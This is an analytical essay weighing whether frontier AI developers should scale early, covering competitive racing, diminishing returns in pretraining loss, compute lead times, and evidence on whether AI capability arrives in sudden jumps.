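Anthropic's strategy depends on this kind of copying. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company's responsible practices attract good staff and favourable attention, and competitors then adopt them too. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

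In November 2026 Amodei wrote that a leading company can pull others upward with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He called this a real tension in the strategy, and said that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He thinks the company's record supports the strategy overall.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic is pushing other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. Someone who thinks Anthropic's own practices are far from adequate, as Mowshowitz does, will think the safety benefits don't make up for the racing. Mowshowitz also pointed to Amodei's concession that a company can set an example, though a less powerful one, without being in the lead.

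That concession matters because the case for leading rests on the extra influence that comes with first place. Amodei's best example, the recruits, depends on Anthropic's reputation for being responsible, which it could presumably keep in second place. Talented people may prefer to work for the leader, and governments may listen to it more closely. But Amodei doesn't estimate how much influence Anthropic would lose by falling a few months behind, or how much its lead speeds up everyone else, so it is hard to check whether his confidence in the bargain is justified.

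### "Others would do it anyway"

People usually defend a developer that scales by arguing that its rivals would soon have done the same. Christiano defended RLHF this way, writing that as the technique became more important, it also became "increasingly overdetermined" that somebody would develop it. He added that safety researchers were a small part of the field and weren't trying to speed it up.

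Conjecture objected that this argument treats research as an efficient market, in which no good opportunity goes unused for long. Markets come close to this only when many well-informed people compete hard. Machine learning had few researchers at the cutting edge, and before ChatGPT they were under little commercial pressure. An idea that seems obvious to one group may therefore go unused elsewhere for years.

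GPT-3 supports Conjecture's view, since Google had the money, chips and engineers to build such a model and still needed a competitor to show that it was worthwhile. That objection has weakened as competition has grown. Several rich companies now look for the same improvements, and a developer that ignores a promising one may lose customers within months. Rivals probably would have built most of today's larger models soon anyway. But nobody can tell how long the field would have taken to think of unusual ideas.

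Conjecture also pointed out that small accelerations add up if every developer excuses its own. Suppose five developers, working independently, would reach a dangerous capability after 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 months. If the fastest stopped, the capability would arrive two months later, but if only one of the others stopped, the date would stay the same. Each can truthfully say that its own work makes little difference, even though the five together determine when the capability arrives.

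Rohin Shah replied that the argument is only that the harm is small, and was never meant to justify working on capabilities for their own sake. A developer defending scaling needs to show a benefit. If others would scale anyway, much of the claimed smoothing benefit disappears, because rivals would soon have used up the same overhang.

### How *f* changes when rivals respond

Shah suggested measuring an acceleration by how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same progress. In the break-even formula, that time is the head start, *A*. If rivals are two months behind, *A* is about two months, however many years of work the leader put in. The size of *A* doesn't affect whether the trade is worth making.

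The rivals' response changes *f*, the fraction of the head start that remains when transformative AI arrives. Suppose a leader reaches a new level six months early. If nobody else reacted and half of this head start remained, transformative AI would come three months sooner and the world would gain three months of late time.

| Further advance caused by rivals and investors | Transformative AI arrives sooner by | *f* | A late month must be worth |
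|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 0.5 | 2 early months |
| 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 0.75 | 4 early months |
| 3 months | 6 months | 1 | No value is enough |

A response worth only three months is enough to cancel the whole benefit. How likely that is depends on whether the leader only makes the response *earlier* or also makes it *bigger*. If rivals and investors do only what they would otherwise have done six months later, *f* can approach 1 but not exceed it, and it will probably stay below 1 because building factories and training engineers takes time. But if a race persuades companies to spend more than they ever would have, or chipmakers to build factories they otherwise wouldn't have built, *f* can rise above 1. Scaling early then shortens the late period as well.

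Christiano's estimate of one half already allows for some of this, since he was considering what happens when AI *looks* more advanced to other people. He made it in early 2023, though, before competition became so intense and open-weight models came within months of the frontier. Nobody has measured the true value, but while developers can still raise their spending, both changes make a value between one half and 1 more plausible than a lower one. The danger is greatest when a leader demonstrates something its rivals had underrated, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, and much smaller when it completes a training run that three other companies have already planned.

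## Are the returns to scaling diminishing?

Both arguments depend on how much capability each increase in compute adds. If another tenfold increase adds little, scaling early does little to bring dangerous AI sooner, but a later burst of scaling on unused chips would also add little capability. If it still adds a lot, both effects are larger.

### A scaling law in numbers

A scaling law is a formula for how pretraining loss falls as compute grows. Its usual form is

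*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* · *C*^(−α)

Here *L* is the loss and *C* is the compute. *E* is a floor that the loss cannot go below with any amount of compute, because text is not perfectly predictable. *A* and α are constants that researchers estimate from training runs. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gap between the loss and the floor by the same factor, 10^(−α), so each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before.

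*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a research update from Magic, a startup that builds coding models, gives results for four training runs, each with about ten times the compute of the one before. The loss is the number of bits the model uses to encode each byte of private code that was not in its training data.

| Training compute (operations) | Loss | Gain over the previous run |
|---|---|---|
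| 10²¹ | 0.246 | |
| 10²² | 0.222 | 0.024 |
| 10²³ | 0.202 | 0.020 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.194 | 0.008 |

A power law with a floor of 0.102 passes through the first three results. Their distances to the floor are 0.144, 0.120 and 0.100, so each tenfold increase removes a sixth of the remaining distance. Three results are too few to test the formula, since almost any three can be fitted by choosing the right floor. On this curve, the fourth run would have reached 0.185, but it reached only 0.194. Returns may be diminishing faster than a power law, or this one run may have gone unusually badly. The fourth run cost about $4 million, compared with about $0.5 million for the third.

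Returns diminished in this sense throughout the years when language models went from writing passable paragraphs to building software. A scaling law describes how well a model predicts text, which is different from what the model can do.

### Why ability can speed up while loss slows down

Suppose a task has 100 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and each tenfold increase in compute halves the model's error rate per step. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any long task that one mistake can ruin.

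| Error rate per step | Fall in error rate | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | | 2% |
| 2% | 2 points | 13% |
| 1% | 1 point | 37% |
| 0.5% | 0.5 points | 61% |
| 0.25% | 0.25 points | 78% |

The error rate falls by less with each model, but the chance of completing the 100-step task rises faster and faster before levelling off. On a 1,000-step task, the last model in the table would still fail more than nine times in ten, so the big gains on that task would be yet to come. The same progress would therefore look like diminishing returns throughout to someone who tracked only the error rate, while someone who tracked only the 100-step task would see AI speed up and then stall.

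The loss alone isn't enough to predict which abilities a model will have. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

### Why pretraining seemed to have stalled

Many people concluded in 2024 and 2025 that pretraining had stopped yielding worthwhile gains. Their best evidence was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 and which was much larger than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 gets 137 on the index Anthropic uses to combine many tests into one score, while the reasoning model o1, which came out earlier and has a weaker base model, gets 142.5.

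According to a report hosted by Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for training AI, public tests had become unreliable because their questions, or close variants of them, often appeared in models' training data. OpenAI therefore also judged GPT-4.5 by its loss on the company's own code, which it had kept out of the training data. The larger model was clearly better on this measure, with a loss of about 0.876 against 0.904 for GPT-4o.

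In *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project were unsure whether a base model two or three times the size of GPT-4.5 would be worth building, or whether OpenAI would reuse GPT-4.5 and put its remaining resources into later training.

Mowshowitz points out that the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. OpenAI's products still improved enormously over that period. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 made dramatic gains over GPT-4 on the tests people cared about at the time, as GPT-4 had over GPT-3.

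The people who spoke of a stall were therefore right that OpenAI's base models had barely improved, but they mistook this for a limit. OpenAI had moved its effort to reinforcement learning, and the loss did fall the one time it built a much bigger base model. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning author Raschka (2026) recalls arguing at the time that pretraining was boring but hadn't plateaued.

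### OpenAI's loss curve bends downward

In November 2026, OpenAI published figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its code. Pachocki thinks the figures matter because a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict a very large body of text, while most other methods only make use of that intelligence.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These differences look tiny partly because of how researchers calculate the loss. Raschka explains that they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next, then average the results.

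A loss of 0.91 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%. This advantage multiplies with each token, so the better model gives a correct passage of 100 tokens about three million times as much probability as the weaker one does (*e*^(100 × 0.15)). That doesn't make it three million times as useful, but it is less surprising that a difference of 0.15 could separate GPT-4 from a model that does original mathematics.

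In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio could be from about four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's Swedish summary of METR's work, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

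Reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate, but takes about one year at the new rate. Overfeed.news reports that Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once the loss is between 0.70 and 0.68. If the 2026 rate continued, OpenAI would reach that range from 0.76 in five or six months.

But the sevenfold figure exaggerates the change, because the earlier line is unusually flat. The loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, half of what it now falls in a year, and then barely moved until GPT-5.3, except in GPT-4.5. The old rate averages the early drop with the long pause, so it understates how fast pretraining improves when a developer is trying hard to improve it.

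The curve also can't show directly whether returns to compute are diminishing, because its horizontal axis is time. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on that axis. With steady growth in compute and an unchanged method, a scaling law implies that the loss falls by a little less each year. In 2026 it fell by much more, so something must have changed. OpenAI may have used far more compute or found better methods. It may also have put more code into its training data, which would improve a model's ability to predict code more than its other abilities.

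### Could the bend be an artefact?

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about the limits of scaling, worries that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely. He also notes that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen code is small.

OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which makes their losses per token hard to compare. The newer method produces fewer, longer tokens, and longer tokens are harder to predict. For example, if a model's total error over a 1,000-token passage is 900, the loss is 0.90. Splitting the same passage into 900 tokens raises the loss to 1.00, although the model is no worse. Magic avoids this problem by dividing the total error by the number of bytes instead of tokens.

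If OpenAI didn't correct for the change, GPT-4o and its successors look worse compared with GPT-4 than they should. That would make the flat years look flatter than they were. It wouldn't explain the steep fall in 2026, unless OpenAI changed its method again.

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December, and METR's researchers thought that its loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, Techkoll reports. They suggest this is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. Each company tests its models on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not their levels, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). A faster fall in a second company's data, though weaker, makes it less likely that OpenAI's test produced the whole effect.

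### What the loss leaves out

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't measure anything the model learns after that. The scores in this table come from Anthropic's index, as oaoage lists them.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
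| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the loss hardly changed but the score rose by 22 points. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) credits much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5's better base model added only 10 points. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

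The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4.5, which never got the reasoning training that o3 did. Raschka describes the stages as complementary, with pretraining giving the model knowledge, later training letting it access that knowledge, and the surrounding software letting it apply it. If so, a better base model may help much more after reinforcement learning than before. OpenAI's 2026 models, which have both a better base and reinforcement learning, fit that view.

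Developers also have to scale reinforcement learning, which means building tasks as well as paying for compute. Anthropic has thousands of training environments, each a task or simulated workplace where a model can practise, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (凤凰网, 2026). Developers can also keep adding to a finished base model. A commenter on *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) noticed from Kaplan's chart that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 came from the same pretraining run, so any differences between them arose after pretraining.

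Loss can also change without a matching change in test scores. METR found no break in the main capability indices when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. In a short research note that Techkoll describes, three METR researchers suggest this may be because models also differ in how much they gain from writing at greater length before they answer. Improvements in this skill can raise test scores while the loss stays flat, and the balance between this skill and loss has shifted over time in OpenAI's models.

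The researchers hypothesize that longer and better reasoning drove progress while pretraining paused, and that pretraining then began contributing again. If they are right, each way of improving AI could have diminishing returns while total progress stays fast, because developers switch to whichever way works best at the time. A temporary plateau in one measure would then be weak evidence that AI as a whole was slowing down.

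### Better methods have done more than bigger runs

Kaplan writes that capability gains in recent years have come mainly from algorithmic progress, and that outsiders usually overestimate the training compute of Anthropic's models. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 with an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Most of the Claude models of 2026, which are far more capable, used fewer than 10²⁶, or at most about five times as many.

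On the curve through Magic's first three results, five times the compute removes only about 12% of the distance to the floor. The curve may not apply to Claude, but it suggests that a fivefold increase would have achieved little by itself. Nearly all of the improvement since GPT-4 must have come from better training methods, better data and reinforcement learning. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz similarly thinks a very large part of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently.

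Magic's third training run matched the loss of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, on private code with 48 times less compute. Getting the same improvement from scaling alone would take about 1.7 tenfold increases in compute. Magic attributes its progress to tens of separate changes in model design, training procedure and data selection, whose effects multiply.

The advantage depends heavily on the subject. Compared with DeepSeek V4 Pro, Magic's methods are 127 times as efficient on worked solutions to mathematics problems, but only 21 times as efficient on mathematics papers. Magic deliberately favours coding and AI research over subjects such as local news and facts about famous people. Some of its advantage comes from this narrower focus, so a company that wanted an equally good all-round model would save less.

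Ordinary improvements are smaller. Magic estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K3 is 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, which came out about a year earlier, and that Meta's Muse Spark is 3.3 times as efficient as Kimi K2. Even a 2.5-fold gain is worth having, since it gives the developer the equivalent of 2.5 times as many chips.

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find and test better methods. Small experiments are an imperfect substitute for large ones. Magic found that many changes that improve tiny models do nothing for big ones. So compute can matter a great deal even if the final training run is modest, and its returns may be much better across a whole research programme than they look in a single run.

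### New computing power takes longer to get

Returns also diminish in a practical sense, because each further tenfold increase in compute takes longer to arrange. Using figures from mid-2025, Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying the resulting model.

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
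|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Investors' caution makes this worse. They don't know what a thousandfold increase would earn, so they prefer to pay for a tenfold increase and see what it brings in before deciding on the next. As lead times grow, they wait longer to see each result. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute and was multiplying it by 2.2 each year. At that pace, the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it until about 2035.

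The delay might be shorter. Epoch AI considers it plausible that each tenfold increase adds only four months, and some companies build quickly. xAI finished its Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days rather than the usual one to two years. A slowdown has not clearly begun either, since the largest cloud companies were still raising their capital spending by more than 50% a year in mid-2026.

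These lead times apply to all of a developer's compute, not to its largest training run. Epoch AI thought that training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers gave training a larger share of their existing chips. That share is probably small. Magic paid about $0.5 million for roughly 1.5 × 10²³ operations, so at the same price a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $330 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was spending roughly $13 billion a year on compute in mid-2025, about forty times as much. The comparison mixes three companies and ignores failed runs, but it suggests that a leading developer could make its largest run much larger without building more computing capacity.

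### Two opposite inferences

People draw opposite conclusions from diminishing returns. Some infer that scaling early is fairly harmless, because each further step adds so little capability. Others infer that chips will accumulate while they have limited use, until somebody finds a method that suddenly makes them much more useful.

GPT-4.5 comes close to a test of the first inference. With it, OpenAI reached a loss in February 2025 that its main models matched only with GPT-5.5, at least a year later. This larger run with the methods of the day brought little danger forward, since GPT-4.5 wasn't dangerous or even OpenAI's most capable model. The loss still fell faster in 2026 than it had in years, so the run had used up little of the later progress and done little to make it smoother.

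We should expect diminishing returns if only compute changes. On the curve through Magic's first three results, a hundredfold increase in compute removes only 31% of the distance to the floor. A developer gains little from that increase whether it scales early or saves up chips and scales later. So if diminishing returns make scaling now harmless, they also make a reserve of chips less dangerous than the smoothing argument assumes.

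Some new methods could change this. A method that makes each operation twice as useful has the same effect as doubling compute, whether the developer has a thousand chips or a million. A large stock of chips increases the gain from a new method only if the method's advantage grows with scale. In an invented example, two methods do equally well at some small amount of compute, but α is 0.08 for the old one and 0.10 for the new one. At 100 times that amount, switching to the new method has the same effect as using about three times as much compute. At 10,000 times, it has the same effect as using ten times as much. Davidson's example of a design that helps large runs far more than small ones is of this kind.

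Reasoning models are the best recent example of a new method arriving when developers already had many chips. Developers could expand reinforcement learning quickly by using the chips they had for pretraining and for serving customers. Progress accelerated markedly as a result. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, though that is much less than an explosion. The next method could have a larger effect, and Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. Lorica reports that he expects AI to contribute to those discoveries.

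The data from 2026 therefore largely undermine the first inference. Returns to compute alone may well be diminishing, but overall progress isn't, and a developer that scales also pays for the experiments that lead to better methods. The second inference is better supported, since leading developers appear to have far more compute than they put into any one training run, and new methods keep arriving. But it only weakly supports scaling now. A bigger run uses some of the spare compute, but it can't capture the gains from a method that nobody has found yet. If the run helps researchers find that method, they will have even more chips to use it on.

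## Does capability arrive in jumps?

The smoothing argument depends on small steps in compute, data and methods producing small steps in ability. Suppose developers could quickly increase their compute a thousandfold, and that this would add 30 points to an index of AI capability. If each tenfold increase adds 10 points, making two of them early leaves 10 points for a late burst instead of 30. But if the first two add nothing and the third adds all 30, making two early still leaves a 30-point jump, now only one tenfold increase away.

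People use "jump" for several kinds of change, which a rising river can illustrate. If the water starts rising two centimetres an hour instead of one, the trend has a bend. If a dam breaks upstream and the water rises two metres in a minute, it has jumped off the trend. If the water keeps rising one centimetre an hour until it tops the embankment, it has crossed a threshold. The town floods suddenly in that case too, but anyone with a gauge who knew the embankment's height could have predicted the day.

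### What Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever sustained.

Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that is already extremely valuable. If many companies are competing to build such systems, they will make each profitable improvement as soon as they can, which leaves few large gains for a single project to find at once.

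The best-known objection to the view that capability grows gradually comes from human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees are closely related, and human brains are only about three times as large, yet chimpanzees can't build rockets. A modest change in design seems to have produced an enormous jump in ability. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for the ability to develop technology, so they were far worse at it than they could have been. AI developers are trying to make useful systems all along, so they should produce systems of intermediate ability on the way.

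Yudkowsky answered in written conversations published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in late 2021. He doubted that markets are good enough at finding ideas to guarantee a smooth approach to transformative AI, and thought that general intelligence might depend on something a system either has or lacks. He also expected regulation to keep AI out of much of the economy, so world output might show little sign of transformative AI before it arrived.

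Yudkowsky had long compared AI to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. The reaction died out as long as each neutron produced, on average, slightly less than one new neutron. One more layer raised the average to slightly more than one, and the reaction grew by itself. This was a threshold in the sense used here, and Enrico Fermi, who led the project, had calculated in advance which layer would cross it. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI, so people might learn where the threshold is only by crossing it.

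The two men struggled to find anything to bet on. Christiano wanted predictions about the next few years, but Yudkowsky thought his own view implied little about them, since the jump he feared might come only near the end. They did settle on one question, whether an AI would by 2025 reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%.

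In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced models that had reached that standard by solving five of the six problems. Yudkowsky had given this result at least twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who had trusted both views equally should now favour Yudkowsky's by about two to one. But the result is stronger evidence about speed than about jumps. AI reached gold much sooner than Christiano expected, but Google DeepMind's systems had already reached silver a year earlier with 28 points, one short of gold.

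### Jumps in older technologies

If large jumps are common in other technologies, they should be less surprising in AI. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 historical trends. The researchers looked for inventions that might have caused a jump, chose measures of progress that each invention might have affected, and collected historical records for those measures.

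AI Impacts measured jumps in years of normal progress. In its worked example, a measure has been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new invention now takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress at the old rate in only five years, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts recorded every jump of more than ten years and called those of at least 100 years large. It also judged whether each jump was robust, meaning that the earlier trend was clear and the new point lay well outside any plausible continuation of it.

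Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of more than ten years. The researchers counted 88 such jumps, but only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events caused them. Some examples:

| Event | Measure | Years of progress at once | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | A cable replaced ships |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing with a military payload | 351 | Aircraft at last had the range |
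| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 | A new source of energy |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of crossing with a military payload | About 500 | A missile must be very fast to fly that far |
| A new superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 | A new class of materials |

Four of the ten events involved crossing the Atlantic. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains why the flight was so far ahead of the trend. Aircraft had become faster year after year, but none could set a transatlantic record until it could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. Once aircraft had that range, the record rose at once by years' worth of gains in speed. With enough range, the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Someone who tracked aircraft speed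 and range separately could have predicted the jump.

AI might follow the same pattern if one weak skill hides progress in the others. An agent that is excellent at every part of a research project but loses track of the project's goal after a day will look useless for projects that last a month. Once it can keep track of the goal for a month, all its other improvements will show up together.

Jumps were also more common where people cared less about the measure. Features of products, such as the size of ships, had 4.6 jumps per trend on average, compared with 0.7 for everything else. The SS *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its designer believed in building a ship that large, and it lost money for years. This pattern favors Christiano's view, since thousands of people are trying to improve the general capability of AI. Nuclear weapons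 fit his view less well. Grace notes that people understood they were possible only when a huge effort to build them was already worthwhile.

Progress became faster from the time of many of the jumps. Fifteen of the trends changed pace sharply, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace presents this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress afterwards, when people would most want a pause.

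We can't use these figures to estimate how likely a jump in AI is. About a third of the trends had a large, robust jump, but AI Impacts (2019) warns that its researchers were deliberately looking for jumps, so the rate for ordinary technologies is presumably lower. The size of a jump also depends on which curve we fit to the earlier points. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a straight or exponential trend in the size of naval ships, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which keeps speeding up towards infinity.

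The two AI trends in the survey were fairly smooth. The best chess program was never more than ten years ahead of the trend, and Grace found even a four-year lead striking. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

However, a threshold of ten years is much too high for AI today. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or a billionfold increase. Even a year of progress arriving at once would let AI complete tasks eight times as long. AI could therefore improve abruptly enough to overwhelm any government without counting as a discontinuity under this definition.

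### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported apparent jumps in existing models in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, models scored close to zero at one size after another, then suddenly did well at a larger size.

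A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the scoring rule. The tests often gave a model no credit unless its whole answer was right. When the researchers gave partial credit for getting closer to the right answer, the same models improved smoothly. They also made vision models appear to gain abilities suddenly, just by choosing a harsher scoring rule.

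The effect is the same as in the earlier 100-step task, which one mistake could ruin. On a 50-step version, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). At 99% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time.

A model doesn't have to become better at the steps themselves to make this leap. It could instead learn to notice a failed step and try it again. If it always notices, and each attempt has an independent 90% chance of success, its results improve as follows:

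| Extra attempts allowed at each step | Success per step | Chance of finishing 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.5% |
| One | 99% | 60% |
| Two | 99.9% | 95% |

Real models miss some of their mistakes and repeat others, so they would gain less. But the example suggests how one modest skill could make a long task possible.

The reply by Schaeffer and colleagues was largely right about the tests, and it implies that careful measurement can make many surprises predictable. But some real tasks yield nothing until every step succeeds, just as a burglar must open all ten locks on a vault to take anything. In such tasks, smooth progress in a model's skills can still have sudden effects.

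### A bend in 2024

A single test is a poor way to tell these patterns apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that a bad model and an extremely bad one can both score 0%. Most tests also become too easy within a few years. For these reasons, Epoch AI's index combines many tests.

Epoch AI uses a method of this kind for a separate mathematics index. It assumes that model *i* answers question *j* correctly with probability

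*P* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, the chance of a right answer rises from 5% to 95% as θ goes from *b* − 3 to *b* + 3, and barely changes outside that range. So steady progress in θ can look like a jump on one question, and averaging over easy and hard questions helps reveal the underlying trend.

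Epoch AI found that progress on its main index sped up by about 90% after April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons, which measure the length of software tasks that AI can complete, sped up by a smaller amount, 40%, in October 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures to find out what sort of change this was. The curves included a straight line, a line with a bend, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and a hyperbolic curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the earlier data, used it to predict the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test. This method penalises curves that fit past data closely but predict badly.

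Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

The initial jump from reasoning models was small. In May 2024 the top score on Epoch AI's index was 132.3, and scores for models that don't reason were rising by about 6 points a year. OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model, scored 135.2 that September, which was roughly two months ahead of the trend and well within the margin of error. The full o1 scored 142.3 in December, about thirteen months ahead. That is a real gain, but it came in two steps three months apart. Since then, the faster growth in reasoning models' scores has mattered more than the initial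 jump.

WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, was the exception, with results best fitted by a single straight line. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers' recent training has not focused on that setting. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule out an acceleration. The other measures mostly test programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best. Progress may have accelerated much more in those fields than elsewhere.

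Epoch AI's comparison dates from April 2026, so it doesn't cover the latest models, and the rate of progress may have changed again since then. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, probably because AI is now doing much of the research.

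### Time horizons and the limits of measurement

METR measures capability in time, a more natural unit than points on an index. It estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task took people who attempted it. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 could do tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, and GPT-5 could do tasks that take about three hours.

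These measurements are much better at revealing a change in the growth rate than a jump. In January 2026 the longest horizon was about five hours, and Cotra forecast 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative. But METR's 95% interval for the model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, those bounds are more than a year of progress apart. The result is therefore consistent with Opus 4.6 being hardly better than its predecessor or far above the trend.

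The slope of the trend is more reliable than the horizons themselves, because errors that affect all models alike mostly cancel out. The forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

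Time horizons also seem to be an uneven measure of capability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) looked at 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Getting from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that improved slightly within the two-to-30-minute range would appear to jump in capability.

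Such statistical choices matter more as AI models complete nearly all the tasks. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one mistake in its statistical model had lowered its estimates of recent AI models' time horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models. A harder set of tasks would help, but long tasks are scarce, and METR often has to estimate how long they would take a person.

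METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

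This kind of work is hard both to measure and to train on because no program can check whether a research idea was good. Human judges can, but they are slow, cost money, and may disagree.

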